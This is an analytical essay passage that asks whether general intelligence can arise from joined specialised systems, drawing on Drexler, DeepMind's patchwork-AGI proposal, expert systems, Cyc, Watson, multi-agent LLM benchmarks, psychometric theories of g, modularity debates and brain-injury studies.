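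Drexler's extra service would help the visitor at the Berlin chess club, whose assistant fails because its engine can't apply the house rule about pieces that have just made a capture. The router could send the rule to that service to be made into a new engine. One program would translate the rule into code that defines the legal moves, another would add that code to the existing search, and a third would play a few hundred test games to check that no capturing piece moved too soon. The visitor would get her answer, and the engine would be available to the next person who asked about the same rule, so the assistant would have learned something even though none of its parts had changed itself.

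With such a development service, the collection could meet a "can learn" definition of general intelligence. Drexler even equates general intelligence with the general ability to develop capabilities. A critic can accept this and still ask whether describing the system as a patchwork explains anything. To cover nearly every task, the service must be able to start from nearly any request, including ones its builders did not foresee. That ability is very close to the definition of general intelligence that this argument started with.

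Drexler has to reply that the development service is itself made of bounded steps that each need only narrow skill. This is plausible for the house rule, where it's obvious which moves are illegal. It is less plausible when a manager asks for something that will make her team argue less. Somebody first has to decide what would count as success, such as fewer arguments or better ones, and no particular subject or skill covers that decision.

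Drexler leaves part of this work to people, since his services follow concrete human goals and draw on models of what people approve of. He also allows that human-like learning may be essential to developing general intelligence, which Russell could agree with. His *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, written after large language models arrived, still describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. Language models make his proposal more practical because they can turn a written rule into code. But a language model is a poor example of a specialised part, since it can do this for chess, cooking and tax law.

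### Agents that trade tasks

In Drexler's picture, people build the service that makes the collection general. Tomašev and his colleagues at Google DeepMind, who cite him as a precedent, think a network of agents might become general without anyone intending it.

Tomašev and colleagues expect such a network for economic reasons. The best AI models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. The researchers expect this demand to produce many cheap specialists, along with routers that send each job to a suitable one. Agents also become specialists when programmers give a model instructions and tools for one line of work, which often makes it worse at others. These agents can't form a general system while they are isolated, so the researchers think standard protocols, which let agents find one another and exchange work, may matter as much as the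 skills themselves.

They use a financial report to illustrate how agents could combine their skills. Agent A divides up the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to look for trends. Agent A then combines the results in a summary that none of the four could have produced alone. In a larger network, agents might buy skills from one another, or break a task down further when no single agent could do all of it. Cheaper trade would make the network denser and more capable.

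This is a good explanation of why specialised agents would multiply and cooperate, but a weaker one of why they would become general. Analysts have written many financial reports, so agent A can follow a known division of labour. For a new task, most of the difficulty may lie in working out how to divide it. Tomašev and his colleagues suggest that the change to general intelligence could be gradual, as skills accumulate, or sudden, if somebody introduced a smarter orchestrator. If it were sudden, the agents would already have had the skills, so the orchestrator would seem to have supplied what was missing.

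The agents in this network also aren't narrow in the way a chess engine is. Tomašev and his colleagues note that the agents may be copies of one base model, with different tools and instructions. Such a network would show that broad but uneven systems can make up for one another's weaknesses. The patchwork view in its pure form is that parts with no ability outside their own task could do the same.

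These researchers propose to recognise a general network by checking whether it routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. We could learn from this what the network can do, but not whether its generality came from the whole network or from a few unusually capable members.

### Who does the coordinating?

Each of these proposals needs something to join the parts, whether a set of K-lines, a development service or an orchestrator. They all face the objection that the joining part may contain the general intelligence the theory was supposed to explain. One way to test this would be to keep the specialists and replace the joining part with a short list of fixed rules. If the system could then no longer deal with anything unforeseen, that would show its generality had been in the joining part.

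The objection can't show that unintelligent parts never add up to intelligence, because a brain consists of cells, none of which is intelligent. But a brain cell doesn't perform a whole task, such as translating a letter or planning a route, as a specialised system does. The brain shows that some unintelligent parts can form a mind when evolution has arranged them over hundreds of millions of years. It remains open whether specialised systems are suitable parts and whether people could find the right arrangement by accident.

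Firms and markets are a more direct reply, because they regularly do things that no member could do or even understand. Tomašev and his colleagues mention research institutes, which can take on problems that even the most widely educated individual couldn't solve. Their other example is a financial market, where prices combine what many people know.

In a market, the coordinator can be as simple as a price. Suppose frost destroys a large part of Brazil's coffee crop, and the price of coffee rises around the world. A café owner in Oslo starts to promote her tea, a supermarket sells smaller packets, and a farmer in Vietnam decides to plant more coffee bushes. Together they adjust to the frost, although nobody planned the response and some of them never heard about the frost. Only the price passed between them, and a number can't contain a hidden intelligence that does the coordinating.

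But the café owner is generally intelligent. Nobody had to prepare her for this price rise. She thought of the tea herself, and if her customers had refused to drink it, she would have thought of something else. A program that can only order coffee when the price is below a fixed limit would stop ordering, and the café would run out. A price can be a simple signal because the people who receive it do the complicated work of deciding how to respond. Singh gives a similar warning about Minsky's metaphor, because the people in a human society are "general purpose" while the agents in a society of mind are specialists.

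Firms and markets show that members with general intelligence can form something much more capable than any of them without an intelligent coordinator, but not that narrow members can form something general. Tomašev and his colleagues come close to this difficulty when they discuss networks that include people. They admit that a human member arguably makes the idea trivial, but they would still count a network as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if it set its own goals and gave people only narrow tasks. But a person given a narrow task still has general intelligence. An engineer whom the network hires to check a bridge for cracks will also notice if it has sent her to the wrong bridge.

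## What happened when engineers joined specialised systems together?

Engineers have been joining specialised programs together since the 1970s. Unlike the people in firms and markets, these programs have no general intelligence of their own, so they are a fairer test of the patchwork view. None of the resulting systems became generally intelligent, but they fell short for different reasons, and one or two worked much better than a sceptic would have expected.

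### Rules that counted the same evidence twice

Expert systems were the first big commercial attempt to build intelligence out of specialist knowledge. A company asked an expert, such as a doctor, to describe the steps in her reasoning, and wrote them down as rules for a computer. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell explains why the industry collapsed in the late 1980s. The rules went from symptoms to diagnoses. Since a symptom rarely proves that someone has a disease, each rule needed a number for how strongly the symptom supported the diagnosis, and the designers had to make up their own arithmetic for combining those numbers.

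MYCIN, an early medical program, combined rules by letting each one reduce the remaining doubt in proportion to its strength. Suppose three rules each support "infection" with a strength of 0.6, one because the patient has a high temperature, one because she is sweating, and one because her pulse is fast. The first rule brings the program's certainty to 0.6. The second removes 60% of the remaining 0.4, which brings it to 0.84, and the third brings it to about 0.94. But a fever makes people sweat and speeds up the pulse, so the program has counted one piece of evidence three times. The problem is worse when rules form a loop, because a conclusion can then count as evidence for itself.

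With a small set of rules, engineers could adjust the strengths until the system got its test cases right. In a large set, the chains were longer, and overcounting and undercounting were harder to avoid. Companies found that their systems became harder to correct and maintain as they grew.

Two of Russell's colleagues, Eric Horvitz and David Heckerman, got better results by reversing the question and asking experts how often a disease produces a given symptom. Suppose 70% of people with meningitis have a stiff neck, as do 1% of everyone else. If one patient in 50,000 has meningitis, a patient with a stiff neck has about a one in 700 chance of having it. In an epidemic where one patient in 100 has meningitis, that chance rises to about 41%. The 70% figure is right in both situations, but a rule that infers meningitis from a stiff neck with a fixed strength must be wrong in at least one of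 them.

So two rules can each be correct in the circumstances the expert had in mind and still give a wrong answer together, because neither rule states those circumstances. Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks, which apply probability theory to causes and effects in any subject, solved much of the problem. This fits the breakthrough view well. But Russell also gives ordinary commercial reasons for the collapse, such as the need for special computers and for programmers who knew an unusual language. And a good method of handling uncertainty would only have produced better expert systems.

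### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought that expert systems broke down because they knew nothing outside their own subjects. Cyc, the project Hanson wrote about, was his remedy. From 1984 his staff used a logical language to type in statements such as "a person can't be in two places at once". In the mid-1980s Lenat thought a few hundred thousand rules might be enough for the program to start learning by reading. When he died in 2023, Cyc contained tens of millions of statements, which had taken about 2,000 person-years and perhaps $200 million.

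Some of these statements contradicted one another. For example, vampires exist in fiction but not in real life. Lenat's team therefore divided the statements into thousands of contexts and required consistency only within each one. They also found that a single general method of logical deduction was far too slow, so they added more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules to Cyc, each for one kind of problem.

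Hospitals, companies and government agencies paid for applications of Cyc, but it never became able to learn most of what it needed by reading. Russell told Carroll that large collections of common-sense knowledge had not proved very useful in practice. He said part of the difficulty is that some of this knowledge is hard to express in logical language, such as what makes an omelette neither runny nor overcooked.

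Cyc's defenders say that it could show every step behind an answer, which a language model can't reliably do. Late in his life, Lenat argued that the two should be combined, with Cyc checking what the language model produced. Defenders can also say that forty years of entering knowledge by hand was not enough. That is hard to rule out, because the company kept most of Cyc private, so outsiders could seldom compare it with anything else. But Lenat's own estimate was too low by a factor of about a hundred, and a defender would need to explain why the next estimate would be more accurate.

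### Watson and its hundred techniques

IBM's Watson is much better evidence for the patchwork view, at least up to 2011. Its software, DeepQA, used more than a hundred techniques to analyse clues, find possible answers and judge the evidence for each answer. None of the techniques was good enough to win at *Jeopardy!* alone. The engineers' main achievement was combining them without working out how each one related to all the others.

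Suppose the clue describes a Warsaw-born physicist who won Nobel Prizes in two sciences. Some techniques search encyclopaedias and news articles and return a list of candidates, including Marie Curie and Linus Pauling. Others then score each candidate from 0 to 1. One checks whether the candidate was a physicist and gives Curie 0.9 and Pauling 0.4. Another checks the birthplace and gives Curie 1 and Pauling 0. A third measures how often the name appears near the words of the clue and gives Curie 0.6 and Pauling 0.8. If these scores are weighted 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, Curie's total is 0.89 and Pauling's is 0.28.

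A learning algorithm set the weights, so the engineers didn't have to. It used thousands of old clues with known answers to find the weights that put the right answer on top as often as possible. If the birthplace check was usually right, it counted for more. The algorithm also turned the totals into a confidence level, and Watson pressed the buzzer only when that level was high enough.

In February 2011 Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, the two most successful players in Jeopardy! history. It won even though no one had a theory of how people answer questions. It also answered "Toronto" in the category U.S. Cities. Category names had been a poor guide to the kind of answer wanted in the old clues, so the algorithm had learned to give them little weight.

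The best-known failure of IBM's attempt to move Watson into medicine was at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, which spent about $62 million on a Watson system for cancer treatment and shelved it without using it on patients. In 2022 IBM sold most of its health data business. Part of the explanation is probably that DeepQA needed a large stock of marked answers to learn how much weight to give each technique. With enough of them, its way of joining techniques could have worked for any subject. Trivia questions have one right answer, so there were thousands of examples to learn from. In medicine, doctors often disagree about the best treatment for a patient, and nobody finds out what would have happened under a different one.

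### The robot that sat the entrance exam

In Japan, Noriko Arai of the National Institute of Informatics led a project, begun in 2011, to get a program into the University of Tokyo, or Todai. Her team built a separate solver for each subject. The mathematics solver translated a problem into a logical formula and used computer algebra to solve it. The history solver searched textbooks for passages that supported or contradicted each possible answer.

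Arai's system, the Todai Robot, never passed Todai's entrance exam, although Russell told Carroll that it had. In 2016 it scored 525 out of 950 on a mock version of the national test that applicants to Todai must take first. This was comfortably above the average candidate's score and enough for many Japanese universities, but well short of what Todai requires, and Arai's team gave up on passing Todai's exam. The robot's mathematics solver did reason, in a fairly strict sense, so Russell was also wrong to say that the system did no reasoning. He was right about the larger point, which Arai also makes, that the robot didn't understand what it read.

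The robot scored 77 out of 100 in world history, where it could look things up, but only 95 out of 200 in written English and 96 out of 200 in Japanese. An English question might ask what someone would naturally say next in a conversation, which the robot couldn't look up in a textbook.

The Todai Robot's solvers were hardly integrated, because they didn't need to be. An exam divides knowledge into subjects in advance and adds up the marks at the end, so the physics solver never had to exchange information with the English solver. That made the exam unusually favourable to a collection of specialists, so it is more telling that the collection still fell short. But the weaknesses lay in the individual solvers, and a better English solver might have been enough to get the robot admitted. The result is therefore better evidence about the language technology of 2016 than about joining parts together.

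### Counting the connections

All these projects had to deal with the number of ways their parts could affect one another. Each of *n* parts can be paired with *n* − 1 others, which makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs when each pair is counted once. Ten parts make 45 pairs and 100 parts make 4,950. If every pair needed its own interface, an engineer who built one a week would need less than a year to connect ten parts and about 95 years to connect 100. Adding one more part to the hundred would take her another 100 weeks.

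A common language removes most of this work. Each part then needs only one interface, to the common language, so 100 parts take 100 weeks and adding another takes one more. Watson's common language was a score between 0 and 1, which was enough because every technique was rating how good a candidate answer looked. Text can express far more than a score, and language models can already read and write it. To connect two of them, an engineer only has to give each one the other's output. This is the main reason joining systems became so much easier after 2022.

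But parts that can talk to each other still have to spend time talking. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, estimated how the total number of steps of reasoning, *T*, grows with the number of agents, *n*:

*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

According to this formula, a team of six needs about 69 steps and a team of ten about 157, while a single agent in the experiments took 7.2 on average. Both team figures are extrapolations from smaller teams, and the number of steps depends heavily on which agents communicate with each other. If the whole team shares a fixed computing budget, each agent soon has very little left for its own work as the team grows.

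Other researchers have also found that small teams are the most efficient. *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book about managing programmers, used the formula for pairs to explain why adding people to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looks for the same effect in teams of AI agents that develop applications. It reports that text processed per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams.

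Passing text between agents also loses information. An agent that has read forty web pages might send another agent a one-paragraph summary. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) connects this loss with a theorem called the data processing inequality. If the second agent sees only the summary, it can't learn more about the answer from it than the forty pages contained, and it will usually learn less. A single agent working alone still has the pages. The theorem doesn't prove that teams are worse, since a good summary can make a problem easier to think about, but it does mean that the summary has to help enough to make up for the information it leaves out.

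### Where teams of agents helped and where they hurt

To isolate the effect of joining agents into teams, Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget. They tested 260 combinations of task, model and type of team, using nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one type of team, agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In the others, the agents debated each other, reported to an orchestrator, or did both. The percentages for teams are changes relative to the single agent's score.

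| Task | One agent | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Tasks at a computer's command line | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Using a team led to an average loss of 0.3% across the six tasks. This average means little, because a different choice of tasks would have changed it, but the spread between tasks is very informative.

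The financial questions split easily into parts. One agent could read the regulatory news, another the company's filings, and a third could look at the effects on its operations, each without waiting for the others. Tomašev and his colleagues use a very similar example to illustrate their patchwork hypothesis, so they chose a kind of task on which joining systems helps.

Crafting is different because each step depends on the one before. To make a wall from a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. In a team with an orchestrator, one agent researched the recipe, which takes no time to look up, and another checked the team's materials, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything useful, and the team had used much of its budget on messages.

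Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task. If that holds, joining agents together matters less as models improve. But on two of the six tasks, command-line work and fixing software, they tried only 20 problems with each combination, so individual results there could be off by 20 percentage points either way. Their formula for predicting a system's performance explains only a little over a third of the variation.

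Two other comparisons suggest that much of the apparent advantage of teams comes from using more computing. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* compares single agents with teams on questions that require several linked facts. When both could do the same amount of thinking, the single agents did as well or better with all three families of models. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that a team with separate planning and executing roles only tied with one agent, at 0.739 each, even with two to three times as much computing.

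Mert Cemri and his colleagues noticed that teams of agents often brought minimal gains on popular tests. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, they collected records of more than 1,600 runs from seven popular systems and classified the failures. Some came from badly specified roles or tasks, some from agents misunderstanding or ignoring each other, and some from poor checking of the result. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 failed discussions between agents. They found that the failures came less often from first-round mistakes than from agents failing to correct a mistake or agreeing on the wrong answer. Many of the failures appeared only after the agents had seen one another's responses, and sometimes the majority persuaded an agent to abandon the right answer.

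That suggests connecting agents may not be enough. A common language lets them exchange bad reasons as well as good ones, so they also need a way to tell them apart.

### When a computer can check the answer

Teams do much better when an outside check can separate good answers from bad. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose 12 long tasks on which a program could score every attempt, such as speeding up code for graphics chips or writing formal mathematical proofs. They gave 100 copies of a fairly small language model 12 hours each. The copies worked alone, in ten teams of ten, or in a single team of 100. Members of a team shared a forum where they could post and read notes, and the researchers kept only the best result.

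The ten small teams beat the 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and by 27% on average. On a task to formalize a difficult theorem, the best of the separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8. The ten small teams also beat the single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried it, by 8% to 30%.

Simple statistics explains most of this. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 attempts will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten about 1.5. On one machine-learning task, single agents had a mean score of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 52.1 + 2.5 × 11.8, or 82. Teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. That is about 13% higher, and the measured advantage was 17%. A team of 100 makes only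 one attempt, so it can't gain from taking the best of several, and its extra members would have to raise its average score a lot to compensate.

On the same machine-learning task, with the same amount of computing, a single team of ten averaged 79.0, while the best of ten agents working alone averaged 69.1. The team's members must therefore have gained something by reading each other's notes, beyond the benefit of having more attempts. At equal cost, teams of the small model also beat a much stronger model, GPT-5.6, on four of the eight tasks where Wang and colleagues could compare them.

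These are some of the best results anyone has had from joining agents, but they support the patchwork view less than they seem to. Each team consisted of copies of the same model, so the researchers weren't combining different skills. The teams also depended on a scoring program, as Watson had depended on its stock of old clues, and hardly anything people want from a general intelligence comes with such a program.

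### Who designs the team

Wang and colleagues also found that teams did worse when one agent, an orchestrator, assigned the work. In financial analysis, however, Kim and colleagues found that teams with an orchestrator did best. The results may differ because analysts already know how to divide up a financial question, whereas nobody knows in advance which approach to a hard optimisation problem will work.

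Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, come closest to testing whether somebody has to understand how the parts fit together. They studied six systems that automatically design teams of agents, choosing the agents' roles and what each passes to the others. They compared these teams with asking one model the same question five times and taking the most common answer. The simpler method usually did better, and some of the teams cost about ten times as much. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics questions, where teams helped two of the strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

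The earlier questions might not have suited teams, so the researchers wrote some that did. Each question gave the share prices of several companies over 30 days and the trades of several investors, and asked which investor could have reached a certain profit first. A team can deal with each investor separately. The automatic systems still lost to the simple method, but a team that the researchers designed beat both, except when it used the oldest model, GPT-4o. In this team, one agent worked out the structure of the question, others looked up prices and did calculations, and ordinary program code assigned the tasks and compared the results.

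When the researchers looked inside the automatically designed teams, they found agents with different job titles doing the same work. Many teams amounted to asking one model several times, and their structure barely changed from one kind of task to another. This supports the top-right position in the table of four, that specialists add up only if people work out how to join them. However, the successful designers understood one kind of question about share prices. They didn't need a theory of intelligence, and their team would be no use for anything else. The experiment also tested only the automatic designers available at the time, and a better one could change the result without anyone learning more about how to divide up work.

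None of these teams had the narrow parts that the pure patchwork view describes, since every agent was a language model that could attempt nearly any question by itself. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026) comes closest to testing specialists. It compares general language models with others that developers had trained further in chemistry or physics. The general models typically did better in every subject, including chemistry and physics. The comparison covers only a handful of fairly small models, and it wouldn't apply to a chess engine, which is far better at chess than any language model. But it suggests that engineers who build a team from specialised language models may get weaker members, even in the members' own subjects, and will still have to work out how to join them.

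## Is human intelligence itself a collection of narrow abilities?

People are the one agreed example of general intelligence. If the human mind were a collection of narrow abilities, the patchwork view would have at least one undisputed success, even though the engineers' attempts fell short. Psychologists began arguing about this, starting with studies of schoolchildren, half a century before anyone tried to build an intelligent machine.

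### The general factor

In *General Intelligence* (1904), Charles Spearman compared how finely English children could distinguish musical notes, shades of grey and weights with how clever other people thought they were. Among the 24 oldest children at a village school in Berkshire, the average correlation between a test of the senses and a rating of intelligence was 0.38. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores match perfectly, 0 when they have no linear relationship and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. Psychologists have since found positive correlations between nearly all mental tests, a pattern they call the positive manifold.

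Measurement error makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Spearman's correction for this error raised the correlation between the intelligence ratings and the sense tests to 1.01. He concluded that whatever the ratings had in common was identical to whatever the tests had in common. But a true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the correction must have been rough, and his sample of 24 children was very small for such a large claim.

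His way of finding a common factor has lasted better. Suppose a large group of people takes four tests and their scores correlate like this:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Digit memory | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vocabulary** | – | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| **Arithmetic** | 0.72 | – | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| **Digit memory** | 0.54 | 0.48 | – | 0.30 |
| **Pitch** | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | – |

Vocabulary correlates with digit memory 1.125 times as strongly as arithmetic does, and the ratio is the same for pitch. Spearman saw that a single common factor would produce such constant ratios. If each test depends on the factor to a certain degree, which statisticians call its loading, then the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. To find the loading of vocabulary, one multiplies its correlations with arithmetic and digit memory, divides by the correlation between those two,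 and takes the square root:

√(0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48) = 0.9

The same calculation gives 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.6 for digit memory and 0.5 for pitch. Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences between people that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for vocabulary but only 25% for pitch. Real tables never fit exactly, so statisticians look for the loadings that come closest. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, the general factor, or *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences in intelligence test scores, and it predicts school results, income and health.

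The statistics on differences between people don't justify concluding that everyone has a general mechanism in their head and that some people's works better. As *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* explains, the theory of general intelligence takes this step from differences between people to an ability inside each person. Suppose a thousand copies of the Berlin assistant run on computers of different speeds, and a psychologist gives them all the same time limit. The copies on fast computers will look further ahead at chess, finish longer translations and find more of the routes. The psychologist will extract a strong general factor from the scores, even though none of the copies can cope with the chess club's house rule.

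The absence of a general factor would not rule out a general mechanism either. If everyone had the same mechanism and it worked equally well in all of them, it would create no differences between people, so no factor would appear.

### Thomson's dice

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced Spearman's pattern with dice. Suppose a boy's score on one test is the total of 20 dice. Thomson leaves five of them on the table, throws 16 new ones, and uses the total of all 21 as the boy's score on another test. If he does this for many boys, the two sets of scores will correlate, because each boy's two scores share five dice. The correlation is the number of shared dice divided by the square root of the product of the number of dice in each test, which is 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.244.

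Thomson designed ten such tests using 145 dice. Most dice counted towards a single test, 36 counted towards several, and none towards more than five. He and his students then threw all 145 dice 36 times, as if testing a class of 36 boys. Spearman's formula for detecting a general factor gave a value near 1 when there was one. For the dice, it averaged 1.04. Thomson worked out that it would take more than a thousand boys to tell his table of correlations from one with a real general factor.

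Spearman objected, correctly, that Thomson had arranged the dice to get this result. Thomson replied that any arrangement that passed the test was enough to show that the test proved nothing. But his later theory doesn't need a special arrangement. In it, the mind contains a large number of independent elements, and each test draws on some of them at random. If one test uses a share *p* of the elements and another uses a share *q*, both will use a share *pq* on average. Dividing by √(*pq*), as with the dice, gives an expected correlation of √(*pq*).

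If two tests draw on shares of 0.3 and 0.5 of 1,000 elements, they use 300 and 500 elements and have about 150 in common. Their correlation is 150/√(300 × 500), or about 0.39, although no element is a general ability. This correlation is also the product of √0.3 and √0.5, so a statistician who assumed a general factor would find loadings of 0.55 and 0.71 and no sign that the assumption was wrong. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) show in *Measuring mental capacity* that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about the brain.

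The idea of overlap is plausible in itself. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* points out that it seems impossible to make a test that measures only one thing. Even a simple arithmetic question also tests reading and memory.

But Thomson's elements are hardly narrow competences. In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) argues that an element that can help with any test is a small piece of general ability, so Thomson has only cut *g* into pieces. This objection applies more to Thomson's later theory than to his dice of 1916, none of which counted towards more than half the tests. Thomson's model also explains why scores correlate without explaining how anyone solves a problem. Tredoux asks what divides a problem among the elements and combines their partial results. Adding up dice needs no organisation, but most hard problems have steps that depend on earlier steps.

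### Abilities that help one another

In 2006 Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed another account of intelligence that doesn't require a general ability. Children might start with separate abilities that help one another grow. For example, a child who knows more words understands more of what her teacher says about fractions. They called this mutualism, after the relationship between species that benefit each other.

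In the simplest version, a person has separate limits for vocabulary and reasoning, and each ability ends up at its own limit plus a fifth of the other's level. Somebody whose limits are both 100 will reach 125 in both. Somebody with the same vocabulary limit but a reasoning limit of 130 will reach about 156 in reasoning and 131 in vocabulary, so better reasoning raises vocabulary by six points. If the limits vary equally and are uncorrelated, the final scores will still have a correlation of 2 × 0.2/(1 + 0.2²), or 0.38. Thomson's model gave almost exactly the same correlation for shares of 0.3 and 0.5, so a single round of testing can't distinguish the two models.

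Testing the same people repeatedly can show whether skill in one area predicts improvement in another. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit et al., 2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Those who began with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning puzzles, and those who began with better reasoning improved more at vocabulary. An older theory holds that people use their reasoning to acquire knowledge, which would explain why reasoning helps vocabulary but not why vocabulary helps reasoning. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same two-way effect in 227 children aged six to eight.

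This is good evidence that the two abilities affect each other, but neither study changed anyone's vocabulary on purpose. A more stimulating school might instead have improved both abilities at different speeds. The evidence would be more convincing if children given extra vocabulary lessons later did better at reasoning puzzles than similar children who weren't.

Of all the accounts of *g*, mutualism is the most favorable to the patchwork view, because it derives a general factor from separate abilities without adding a general mechanism. But it attributes the positive manifold to abilities helping one another improve, not to the joining of finished skills. The Berlin assistant lacks this kind of help, since its chess engine doesn't improve when its translator learns new words.

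### A few shared processes

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) keeps Thomson's idea that tests overlap but gives some processes a much larger role. Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021), in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, describe it as having two kinds of process. Specific processes, such as handling words or shapes, matter only to tests of that kind. Executive processes, such as ignoring a distraction or switching between rules, matter to most tests. On this theory, *g* summarizes what the tests share and doesn't cause anything.

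*How Executive Processes Explain the Overlap between Working Memory Capacity and Fluid Intelligence* describes executive processes as a bottleneck. For example, a man working out a restaurant bill in his head has to remember the subtotal while he calculates the tip. If he forgets it, being good at arithmetic won't help. He would have the same trouble following a long sentence or a set of directions.

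The theory would be much stronger if somebody could identify these processes and show that they account for the correlations. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports one encouraging result. People did worse at reasoning puzzles when a second task took up their executive processes, but not when it only took up their memory for sounds or images. However, the same paper notes that the theory doesn't specify which executive functions are involved. When Frischkorn and von Bastian looked for them in tests of ignoring distractions, switching tasks and clearing items from memory, the general factors they found reflected processing speed. That result is awkward for the theory because it resembles the example of the thousand Berlin assistants running on faster and slower computers.

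If process overlap theory is right, human intelligence contains many narrow processes and a few that work on any subject. Russell could accept that description, since he thinks machines need a few domain-independent methods and a great deal of knowledge.

### Can a module decide what is relevant?

Philosophers and evolutionary psychologists have a separate debate about narrow abilities, in which test scores hardly matter. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think that evolution gave people many specialised mental modules, each for a problem our ancestors often faced. They point to a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Most people fail when the rule is about letters and numbers, but they do much better when the rule is that only adults may drink beer and they have to catch somebody breaking it. Cosmides and Tooby attribute this to a module for detecting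 cheats. Massive modularity is the claim that the whole mind, including the parts that reason, consists of modules.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor had made the idea of mental modules respectable, but he thought they existed mainly in perception and language. A module in his sense has access only to its own kind of information. This is why, in some optical illusions, two lines still look unequal after we have measured them and know they are the same length. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor argued that reasoning can't work like this. In *The Mind Almost Works That Way*, Clarke identifies inference to the best explanation as the central difficulty. Whether an explanation is simple, or a fact is relevant, depends on how it fits with everything else a person believes.

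Suppose a woman comes home to find water on her kitchen floor. A module for household repairs would lead her to check the dishwasher and the pipes. But she remembers that her upstairs neighbour complained yesterday that his daughter always forgets to turn off the bath. She heard this as gossip about a family, and nothing marked it as information about plumbing. A module with access only to facts about plumbing would therefore miss it. If the module had access to everything she knows, it would no longer be a module in Fodor's sense.

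Fodor had raised a related problem in 1998, which *Review of Jerry Fodor, The Mind Doesn’t Work That Way* (2001) quotes. Something has to combine the results of all the modules, and he wrote, "I don’t see how there could be a module for doing that." Minsky, Drexler, and Tomašev and his colleagues face the same difficulty with the part that coordinates the others. Peter Carruthers, a philosopher who defends massive modularity, has suggested that language does much of the combining, because one sentence can combine the results of several modules. The Berlin assistant also used English to combine results.

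According to Pinker (2005), in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, Fodor conceded that a massively modular system could in principle find the best explanation, but thought such a system implausible on other grounds. Pinker also argues that Fodor sets too high a standard for common sense. Scientists have taken centuries to work out which facts bear on which theories, and common sense is much less impressive. The woman in the kitchen, for example, might easily have forgotten her neighbour's complaint and called a plumber. Pinker adds that he never claimed the mind's specialised parts were sealed off from one another, any more than the heart and lungs are.

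Pinker is right that Fodor's argument works best against sealed modules. But if every part can consult everything the woman knows, something still has to pick the one useful fact out of thousands, and do so for floods, illnesses and quarrels alike. Sperber (2001), in *In defense of massive modularity*, thinks that Fodor's new arguments favour modules, but admits that nobody understands the mind's architecture well enough to do more than "speculate intelligently".

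Fodor's argument doesn't support Russell either. Fodor thought that global judgements of this kind were a problem for any theory on which the mind is a computer, not only for theories with modules. If that were true, no new method running on a computer would help.

### Damage to the brain

Brain injuries provide a more direct test, because they can remove one part of the system while leaving others working. The neuroscientist John Duncan has studied what he calls the multiple-demand network, a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes (at the front and towards the upper back of the brain) that become active during many kinds of difficult task. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* suggests that complex behaviour requires selecting and assembling the right components for each stage of a task, which this network may do.

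In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 people with lasting brain injuries. They measured fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, with puzzles made of shapes and letters. They used each patient's age and reading test result to estimate what the patient would have scored before the injury, with 33 healthy people as a guide. They also used brain scans of other healthy people, 63 for the multiple-demand network and 220 for the language network, to estimate how much of each injury lay in each network.

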